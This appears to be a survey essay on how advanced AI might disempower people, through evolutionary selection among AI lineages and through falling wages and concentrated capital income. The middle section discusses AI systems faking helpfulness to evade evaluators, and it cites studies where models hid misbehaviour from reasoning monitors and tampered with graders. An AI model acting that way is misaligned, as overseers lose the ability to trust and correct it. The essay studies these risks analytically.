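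*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may not be able to rely on one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for the state to tax AI companies, because companies can also influence voters and the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway legislation and public opinion. Companies that gain from replacing people would likewise have more money to lobby for further replacement. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone AI has displaced, those people come to depend on the state just as it has less need of them. Culture might not help either. Destructive ideologies used to die out with the communities they ruined, but AI systems could keep spreading one that had no living followers.

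This shows that the institutions could drag one another down, not that they must. Governments eventually restricted tobacco despite opposition from a rich industry, although they still needed healthy workers and taxpayers at the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. The criticism has some force because people have more time to interrupt a slow process than a sudden one, but they would have to notice the problem during what looks like a boom.

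### A formal model of selection for helpful AI

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) supplies much of the model that Cowen asked for. Lo and Zhao study *lineages*, groups of AI systems with the same inherited design, such as a family of models from one developer. Each lineage has many *instances*, or running copies, which all use the same amount of compute. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

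In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into producing more instances or uses a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing this service "aligned" behaviour. "Helpful" is a clearer word, because the behaviour has to both benefit people and slow the lineage's growth, which is narrower than doing what an owner wants.

AI lineages that help people seem likely to lose to those that don't, because a thriving human population benefits all lineages but only the helpful ones spend resources supporting it. Selection can favour helpfulness only if people reward helpful lineages in particular.

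Lo and Zhao find such a reward in *shared failures*. The copies of an AI system use the same software and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them. People then decide which copies to restore. If they prefer those that have been helpful, then helping, though a slight disadvantage in normal times, makes a copy more likely to be restored.

Suppose a shared failure happens in a fraction p of generations. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they tell the two apart. H is the number of new instances that each human restoration makes possible, R is the number per instance that the lineage can restore without people, and m is normal growth. The average number of instances that each one leaves to the next generation is then:

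| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | m(1 − c) | sH + R |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s)H + R |

Growth compounds over generations, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. That lineage has a helpful share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(R/H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is high if failures are common and help is cheap. The second subtracts for people's mistakes, since self-directed instances that people restore by accident get the insurance for free. The third subtracts for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

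For a small example, let failures happen in one generation out of twenty (p = 0.05), let help cost a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.1), and let people judge correctly 95 percent of the time (s = 0.95). Set m = 1.5, H = 1 and R = 0.1. The formula gives

f = 0.5 − 0.053 − 0.106 ≈ 0.34

Over twenty generations with one failure, a fully self-directed lineage grows about 330-fold and a fully helpful one about 310-fold. A lineage in which 34 percent of instances are helpful grows about 520-fold. It grows slightly less than the self-directed lineage in each normal generation, but it keeps 46 percent of its instances when the failure occurs, compared with 15 percent for the self-directed lineage.

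### Two thresholds, and how lineages cross them

Selection favours some helpfulness only if people judge accurately enough and the lineage depends on them enough. The accuracy s has to be greater than

[(1 − p)c(1 + R/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

and the lineage's own repair capacity, relative to people's, has to be less than

(2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, the most successful lineage does nothing for people if they judge correctly less than 79 percent of the time, or if the lineage's own repair capacity is 42 percent or more of people's.

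Lineages could cross the dependence threshold by putting resources into their own backups. In the example, each unit of resources used to help people yields nine units of extra restoration after a failure. If a unit used for self-repair yielded more than nine, selection would abruptly switch from favoring help for people to favoring self-repair.

Growth alone can have the same effect. If people's total repair capacity is fixed, a larger AI population leaves less for each instance. In the example, the AI population would cross the threshold after growing a little more than fourfold, which takes about four normal generations. This applies to repairs that use up labour or equipment, but not to software patches, which can serve any number of copies.

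People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't do it still get most of the benefits. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit their willingness to check, so if everyone benefits equally, the people who check gradually die out. If those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but usually only once enough others are doing it. This is the least realistic part of the model, because nobody inherits a habit of inspecting software and governments can pay inspectors out of taxes. The temptation to leave checking to others is still real, especially between countries.

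### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

Helpful AI behaviour can survive selection and still not save people. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow steadily without AI, and that helpful AI activity speeds up this growth while self-directed activity slows it down. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people, up to a limit.

Suppose a helpful instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm. Suppose also that people's natural growth could make up for a fifth of the harm that an entirely self-directed AI population would do at that limit. The helpful share then has to exceed (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40 percent, for the human population to keep growing. With the other figures from the example, the result depends on how well lineages can repair themselves:

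| Lineage's own repair capacity, relative to people's | Helpful share that selection favours | Human population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 43 percent | Grows |
| 10 percent | 34 percent | Declines towards zero |
| 30 percent | 13 percent | Declines towards zero |
| 50 percent | None | Declines towards zero |

At 10 percent, people die out even though a third of all AI activity still benefits them. People would have to be right 99.6 percent of the time to prevent this by better judgement alone.

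The outcome is different if AI lineages cannot repair themselves at all. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer AI systems, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply and the number of people recovers. Butler was roughly right in this case, because AI cannot drive people to extinction without destroying itself.

In intermediate cases, chance can determine whether the human population grows or declines. If a larger human population can restore more AI systems, human population growth encourages AI to be helpful, which speeds up the growth, while decline makes AI less helpful, which speeds up the decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human population growth within ten human generations. In the two runs they show in detail, the outcome depended on early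 failures, which held back the AI population while the human population grew.

### What the model says about Cowen's two points

Cowen's first point does well. Besides restoring AI systems after failures, people in the model can reward them in normal times with money, data or hardware. If B is the size of this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever

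(2s − 1)B ≥ c

In the example, a reward of 11 percent is enough. Customers who pay for good service might easily provide that much, and no failures would be needed.

His second point, about contracts, is weaker when people cannot judge systems accurately. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the number of copies of any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. They suppose that honest help reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent, and that evaluators are wrong a tenth of the time. Honest help is then the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. If the penalty is smaller, systems do better by accepting it than by helping honestly, and if it is larger, they do better by faking, because evaluators mistakenly penalize one honest system in ten but never a successful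 fake.

AI systems have already shown behaviour of this kind. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and strong training pressure led the models to hide it. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which many of roughly 1,200 AI agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. These cases show that faking is possible and that training can encourage it, but not that faking systems win customers from honest ones.

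The model has two large gaps. It assumes that self-directed AI harms people. It does not derive that harm from production or competition for resources, so the reason for it would have to come from the Malthusian argument. Lo and Zhao also consider the parameters hard to estimate and treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

Selection in the model can also be very slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three AI populations that had become largely helpful under human control, then removed that control. After one human generation, at least 87 percent of AI activity was still helpful. The populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to come close to their long-run levels. The change is much faster if people stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems. If helpful systems then reproduce 5 percent less than self-directed ones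 in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its initial value within one human generation.

### What carries over from biology

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them is no reason to expect harm. Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve includes languages, musical genres and car designs. Car makers copy successful models and drop unsuccessful ones, and cars have mostly improved as a result, because buyers wanted reliability and governments required safety.

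Unlike wild animals, AI systems spread because people choose to copy them, and developers can retrain or withdraw them. Domestic animals are a closer comparison. People have bred dogs, for example, to be friendlier than wolves.

Hendrycks is right that competition can leave people with little choice. A firm under pressure to cut costs has reason to prefer an AI system that deceives regulators or works well without supervision, but it still has no reason to prefer one that deceives its owner. Competition therefore selects for AI that betrays its users mainly when they fail to notice, as in Lo and Zhao's model of faking. It can select for AI that serves its users at other people's expense even when the users know what the AI is doing.

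This makes the argument about institutions stronger than the argument about selfish AI. A firm might replace its bookkeeper with a cheaper AI system. The system may be honest, obedient and pleasant to use, and the firm will order more copies for those reasons. Human choice has then worked as Cowen expected, but the bookkeeper has still lost their job. AI that evolves to please people will please those who pay for it, so people who lose their income also lose their say in which systems spread.

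For now, every AI lineage depends heavily on people, who build the chip factories, run the power stations and replace broken hardware. AGI could by definition do all of this work, so it would end that dependence. People could still refuse to let AI systems run their own supply chains, but they and their competitors would all have to keep refusing even when allowing it was cheaper.

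## The argument that people will still have well-paid work

The case for displacement depends on work going to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. Many economists accept this and still expect people to have good jobs, because using an AI system for one task means giving up other work it could do, and that opportunity cost might be too high for most tasks.

The economist Noah Smith made this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published in 2024 and republished in 2026 with a new introduction. He grants that AI may one day do every conceivable task better than people. His argument rests on *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse than they are at making everything.

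Smith's first example, which he traces to the economist Paul Samuelson, is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

The second example applies this to AI. Suppose that with a certain amount of computing, an AI can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. If the AI works as a doctor, society gains $1,000 of medical care but gives up $2,000 of engineering. Society does better if the AI works as an engineer and the human treats the patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as the human doctor.

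This works only because AI is in short supply. The venture capitalist has limited hours and cannot copy himself. Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way but does not limit people, whose brains and muscles don't run on chips. He adds that people might earn a great deal in a society that AI had made rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, rich customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

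Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for opportunity cost to matter. Smith replied that opportunity cost never disappears, however much AI there is. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society demands more from AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses.

But Smith claims only that well-paid work for everyone is possible. It requires a limit that holds back AI but not people. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. If firms could make more compute just by using more energy, AI's owners might outbid other people for energy. Smith thinks other obstacles make this unlikely, such as the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years. Even so, he shares the pessimists' main fear about resources, and in his 2026 introduction he recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people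 need.

### What two centuries of machines can show

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025), argues from history. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60 percent of national income. He gives four reasons:

- Automation makes goods cheaper, so customers have more to spend on other things. When machines made food cheaper, people bought more clothes and cars.
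- Investors build more equipment, which makes the remaining workers more productive.
- Some new machines replace old equipment and not people, as when a tractor replaces a horse-drawn plough.
- Automation creates new tasks, partly because inventors look for ways to use the workers it has freed.

The steady labour share offers limited reassurance, because it comes from a period in which every product needed workers somewhere, and AGI would end that period. Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that, in a sense, nobody has yet fully automated anything, because people still have to make the machines and their parts. Across the whole supply chain, labour still accounts for about half the value of American computers and electronics.

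Tabarrok also argues that ordinary workers have already withstood competition from more capable people. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into each worker's labour market. Many of them were better than low-skilled workers at every task, but low-skilled workers' incomes still rose. He first explained this by comparative advantage, since someone who teaches at a university cannot work on an assembly line at the same time.

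A month later, in *What about the horses*, he instead attributed the rise in wages mainly to technology and capital growing faster than the number of workers. This explains the history better but makes it a weaker guide to AGI, because the number of AI workers could grow far faster than any human population. One commenter on the post estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. For wages to keep rising, technology and capital would have to grow faster than a workforce that includes AI.

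### The same advantage at $50 an hour and at ten cents

This example of comparative advantage uses invented figures. In an hour, one running copy of an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 20 units of care. A person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 units of care. The AI gives up five units of research for each unit of care, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in care, even though the AI produces ten times as much care per hour.

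The person's pay depends on the price of an hour of the AI's time, because nobody will pay a person more for a unit of care than the AI would charge.

| Price of an AI hour | Price of a unit of care from AI | Most a person can earn in an hour of care | Most a person can earn in an hour of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25 | $50 | $5 |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

In both cases the person earns ten times as much from care as from research, so comparative advantage has not changed. But ten cents an hour, unlike $50, is not a decent wage. Someone who works eight hours a day and needs $15 a day to live could survive on care work only if an hour of AI work cost at least $18.75.

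The core of Barnett's reply to the optimists, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is that comparative advantage shows who should do which job and that both sides gain from trading, but not that the gain is large enough to live on. There will always be a job for someone willing to work for almost nothing, but that would reassure few people. Tabarrok concedes that higher wages are "not always and everywhere guaranteed".

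The example also shows the flaw in Smith's answer about abundance. AI can become cheap even though the supply of compute will always be finite, just as pencils are cheap although their supply is finite. However valuable the best uses of AI are, strong demand keeps its price high only until competing suppliers add enough copies to bring the price down to their costs. In the same way, a venture capitalist who could copy himself for less than a secretary's pay would have no reason to hire a secretary.

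### Is compute scarce?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. An H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Patel explains that smarter models have made each hour of chip time more valuable, as we would expect if Smith's argument is right.

But a worker's pay depends on what it costs AI to do the same job, which is the rent for an hour of chip time multiplied by the number of chip-hours the job takes. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Suppose that AI needs $260 of computing to do what a person does in an hour. At this rate, it will need $20 a year later and about $1.50 the year after that. Nursing and plumbing may not follow the same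 trend, but where it holds, the limit on pay falls quickly even while chips get more expensive.

Scarce compute might protect people's wages for some years after AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if the agents used the most advanced models. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The world has more than three billion workers, so the agents could not replace everyone even if they could do every job. However, the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so scarce compute is an unreliable protection in the longer term.

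### Whether people and AI have to be equally good at everything

Tabarrok also objects that Barnett's formula treats AI as a *perfect substitute* for people. He takes this to mean that AI is better than people by the same factor in every job, which he thinks is very unlikely. An AI system might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Even workers with and without a college degree are not perfect substitutes for each other. As long as the factors differ, people can specialise in the work where AI's advantage is smallest. Horses could not do this, because engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything.

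The AI's advantage also differs between jobs in the care example. It is 100 times better than the person at research and ten times better at care, and the person's pay still falls to ten cents. The difference in advantage determines which job the person takes, but the cost of AI limits what that job pays. A commenter on Tabarrok's post made a similar point about horses. An engine may have 100 times a horse's power and only ten times its pulling force, but a buyer who cares about either will choose the engine. Tabarrok's argument requires a stronger assumption, such as that AI cannot do some work or that some customers prefer a person.

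Comparative advantage may not even determine who does a task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) analyses jobs made up of a sequence of steps. It proves that, depending on the steps before and after, a firm may give AI a step that a person could do at lower cost, however large the person's advantage. For example, a clinic might use AI to read a patient's message, find the right file and write a reply. A person might find the file more cheaply, but bringing someone in for that step alone could cost more than it saved.

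### What a person is worth in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a more rigorous case for optimism about wages. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes two assumptions. AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. The amount of any given kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute that AI needs to do one unit of it. A high α can also represent work in which people value a human touch, on the assumption that enough compute can make up for its absence.

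Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* is essential for growth, so if the amount of it stays fixed while the economy keeps growing, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. *Supplementary work* is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price rising without limit. This may include hospitality, the arts and customer support.

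The first result is that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. This is surprising because the theory of comparative advantage seems to imply that AI and people should each specialise. Suppose they did, with AI running the power stations and people repairing the power lines. As compute grew, AI could generate a thousand times more electricity, but the number of people repairing lines would stay the same. The economy would have far too much generating capacity and a severe shortage of repairs. Long before then, it would be profitable to use some of the compute for repairs.

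Restrepo notes that this doesn't contradict the theory, which doesn't require everyone to specialise. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country usually makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. An economy with abundant compute is like the large country. People can still specialise in repairs, but they have to accept the price at which AI would do them.

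A worker is then worth the compute that they save. Restrepo defines a worker's *compute-equivalent units*, or CEU, as the compute AI would need to replace them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. If A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, the wage is

wage = A × CEU

In the care example, an hour of a person's care saves a tenth of an AI hour, while an hour of their research saves only a hundredth. With compute measured in AI hours, the person's CEU is 0.1. Their hourly wage is therefore $50 when an AI hour is worth $500, and ten cents when it is worth a dollar.

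AI may never take over some supplementary work, but that work pays less than A × CEU, because firms would use compute instead if it paid more. People would keep these jobs because so many workers were available that automating the work was not worthwhile. They could therefore keep their jobs without their wages rising.

### High wages and a vanishing share

Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's effect, so better computers make workers more productive. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, they simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

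Y = A × (total compute + everyone's CEU)

Doubling the compute then raises output a great deal without raising what a worker contributes, so wages level off while the economy keeps growing.

In the future Restrepo describes, workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹⁷ each, eight billion people would perform about 8 × 10²⁶. If the world's computers matched that figure, workers would receive half of all income, and if computers reached a thousand times that figure, about 0.1 percent. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's future it would barely be affected, which explains the chapter's title.

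Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100, and the predicted wage varies by the same factor. AI may also need much less computing than a brain for the same work, which would lower the wage. The formula shows what wages depend on, but we can't yet use it to tell whether people would earn enough to live comfortably.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that average wages would be at least as high as in a world without AGI. Imagine that a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked there as people used to. Restrepo assumes *constant returns to scale*, meaning that a smaller version of the economy produces proportionally less, so each of them would produce as much as workers did before AGI. If they were earning less than that outside the zone, moving them there would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much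 as it can, so they cannot be earning less.

The proof covers only the average, so some workers could still lose badly. How they lose depends on what limits AI. If AI methods are available but compute is short, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, each breakthrough spreads at once and wages can jump up or down. Workers lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable once AI takes over their last protected task.

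### Objections to Restrepo's proof

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof compares a world with AGI to one with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

The objection is serious because workers who moved to a zone without AGI would want to take today's machines with them. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day with equipment that rents for $40 a day, and keeps the remaining $60. If AGI makes the same equipment worth $70 a day to other users, the rent rises to $70 and the worker keeps only $30. Employers outside the zone then have to offer only a little more than $30. Rents might fall once firms had built more equipment, but the rising cost of renting an H100 shows that rents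 can stay high for years. The proof therefore does not guarantee that wages would be higher than they are now.

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, since others, such as rare earth minerals, could limit growth however much work AI can do. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails in this case, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. He answers that AGI would help increase the supply of both. He also shows that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and remarks that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land could earn less and pay more rent.

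Another objection is that compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes, which would be better for workers, at least for a time. Thompson and colleagues point out that the annual improvement in ordinary processors dropped from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, but they will meet the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as inspecting products. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI has more recently reported costs falling much faster, by a factor of 13 each year, but for different tasks.

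Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that automation could take a long time to finish. In their model, AI learns each task from data that the economy generates, so workers in effect train their replacements. If automation is eventually completed, wages rise at first and then stagnate, much as in Restrepo's model. But as long as the supply of capital is fixed, people keep a long tail of tasks that AI could do but for which compute is too expensive. Smith's argument therefore describes this period fairly well, except that wages don't keep rising with output.

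Wages in this model grow without limit only if automation remains partial. Automation can remain partial if different kinds of work can easily replace one another, because firms then concentrate capital on the tasks for which they already have the most data. But Farboodi and colleagues show that if data from each task helps AI with similar tasks, and through them with all the others, automation becomes complete in the long run, whichever tasks AI learns first.

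### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how wages change as automation advances. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assumes that automation moves steadily from the simplest to the most complex. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new capital raises wages again. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on whether automation or investment is faster.

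Labour stays scarce, and therefore well paid, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. People still have tasks that no machine can do at that point, but there are too few of these tasks to keep everyone busy. The remaining workers have to compete with machines, and an hour of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

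Wages can fall suddenly after rising. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent. Rising wages while machines take over most tasks would therefore be poor evidence that wages will stay high once machines can do the rest.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages can grow forever, provided that automation is not too fast. Korinek and Suh's formula, with the values they use in their simulations, gives these long-run results:

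| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None, after wages collapse |

Faster automation is better for workers up to 9 percent a year, because there is plenty of capital to put to use. Above that rate, investors cannot build capital quickly enough to make up for the tasks workers lose. Growth of 18 percent a year would be far outside historical experience, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

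If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulate AGI arriving in 20 years and in five. In the slower case, wages grow slightly and then collapse before AI takes over the last task. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. In a third simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

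Smith cites this model in support of his view because wages in it never fall to zero, but the model does not show whether people could live on those wages. Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh's figure for the wage after full automation depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extrapolate from today's economy. Other, equally reasonable choices could give almost any wage.

Trammell supposes that firms can use capital either to build robots that replace people or to build equipment that people and robots both use. The wage then depends on the cost of robots relative to equipment. If a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, making robots eight times cheaper to build will halve the wage, but making both eight times cheaper will leave it unchanged.

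In Trammell's example, expensive robots are the ones that leave people with good wages. Tabarrok, by contrast, thinks the worst outcome for workers would be fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without making society much richer.

### Why Restrepo and Barnett disagree

Restrepo and Barnett both assume that AI can do every job, and neither expects comparative advantage alone to keep wages up. They reach different conclusions because output can grow with compute alone in Restrepo's model, while Barnett's includes a fixed factor, such as land, that limits output.

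In the care example, the person's wage falls from $50 to ten cents an hour when the price of an AI hour falls from $500 to $1. But everything the AI makes becomes cheaper too. A unit of research that used to cost $5 now costs one cent, so an hour's wage still buys ten units. If AI made everything that people buy, and needed only compute to do it, the fall in the wage would do no harm. Restrepo's economy works this way, which is why extra compute does not make his workers poorer.

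Now suppose that a meal costs $5 because of the land and energy it requires, and that cheaper AI does not lower that price. An hour's work bought ten meals at the old wage, and buys a fiftieth of a meal at the new one. Barnett worries about this situation. In Restrepo's terms, A keeps falling as more AI workers share the same land, and the wage falls with it.

Restrepo's model probably fits the early years better, when natural resources still account for only a small share of income. But his assumption that compute grows without limit is harder to defend for later years. To cover physical work, he treats compute as a bundle of computing capacity and energy, so his model also assumes that the energy supply keeps growing. He cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could eventually grow from about 10²¹ to 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would take more energy than is available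 on Earth.

In Korinek and Suh's most cautious scenario, machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain for people, and wages rise forever. When they add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Tasks that only people can do are therefore not enough to keep wages rising if something else limits how much capital the economy can use.

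This makes Smith's proposal to restrict data centres more important than his argument about comparative advantage. A limit would keep AI expensive, so people could charge more for their work, and it would leave more land and energy for growing food and heating homes. It would also make everything that AI produces more expensive. Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off in slowing automation. Workers can gain significantly, but society gives up a growing fraction of its potential output, which makes lifting the restriction increasingly tempting.

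In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from other sources.

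## The argument that people can live from what they own

The most obvious other source of income is property. If AI does all the work, the money that employers used to pay workers goes to owners instead, so someone who loses a salary could gain more than that in dividends and rent.

People can receive this income as dividends from companies whose shares they own or as rent from tenants. Pension funds collect both for members who may never have chosen an investment. People who live in homes they own receive no rent, but rising rents don't hurt them either. Governments that own land or companies can spend the profits on their citizens.

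A person who needs $15 a day to live, as in the earlier examples, spends about $5,500 a year. Savings of $110,000 would cover that at a 5 percent return after inflation, and $55,000 would at 10 percent. Land could bring in even more. In the earlier example where labour and capital grew a thousandfold, the rent on an acre rose to $5,020 a day. The owner of a tenth of an acre would collect $502 a day, more than eight times the old wage of $60.

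Today, returns on capital fall when people save more, because machines need workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives the example that a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As capital accumulates, labour becomes more valuable, which has helped keep capital owners' share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 percent. Robots that could do all the work would not need people to operate them, so additional robots would stay useful. Trammell therefore expects the owners' share to approach 100 percent.

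### Who owns little today

Many people own too little to live on, whatever return it earns. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42 percent held no stocks.

Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

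The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house is of no use for making chips or robots, and most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners might therefore wait a long time for a windfall like the one the owner of a tenth of an acre receives in the example.

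Ordinary savers also have trouble buying into the companies that may grow fastest. Private firms, which don't sell shares on the stock market, have gone from holding 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth. On this argument, everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell thinks the gaps would widen, because the rich save more and can make investments that are closed to others. High returns magnify these differences. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests all its returns while the other spends a quarter of them. At a return of 5 percent, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 50 years. At 20 percent, it is more than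 eight times as rich.

Poor countries would be in a similar position. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because they could import modern equipment and have underused workers operate it. Once robots can replace those workers, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Natural resources would help only a little at first, since they earn roughly 5 percent of world income and foreigners own much of poor countries' underground resources.

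### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how AI might shift income from American workers to owners of capital by 2030. Their model has two groups of workers. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, where AI can take over tasks. The rest, such as builders and electricians, do work that AI in the model cannot do. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones, mostly in the other group.

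The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total income from work, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
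| Total income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They fed the answers into the model, and the median results were close to the substantial scenario.

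In the extreme scenario, almost the entire increase in output goes to owners of capital. Yet workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. They receive 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, which is the share they would have had of the smaller economy. Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, calls this the central point of his own research on redistribution. (He is not the Maxwell Tabarrok who argued that AGI will not make labour worthless.)

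For any labour share s, workers as a group lose no income if AI makes the economy at least 0.60/s times as large as it would otherwise have been. If the share is 30 percent, for instance, the economy must be twice as large. Alex Tabarrok extended the three scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one would require a transfer to keep total labour income from falling, because growth makes up for the smaller labour share in the other two.

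### What the total hides

Workers' total income does not show how individual workers fare. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that cognitive workers together earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, because they have fewer jobs and lower pay. Workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount, so an electrician does very well while an accountant may have no income.

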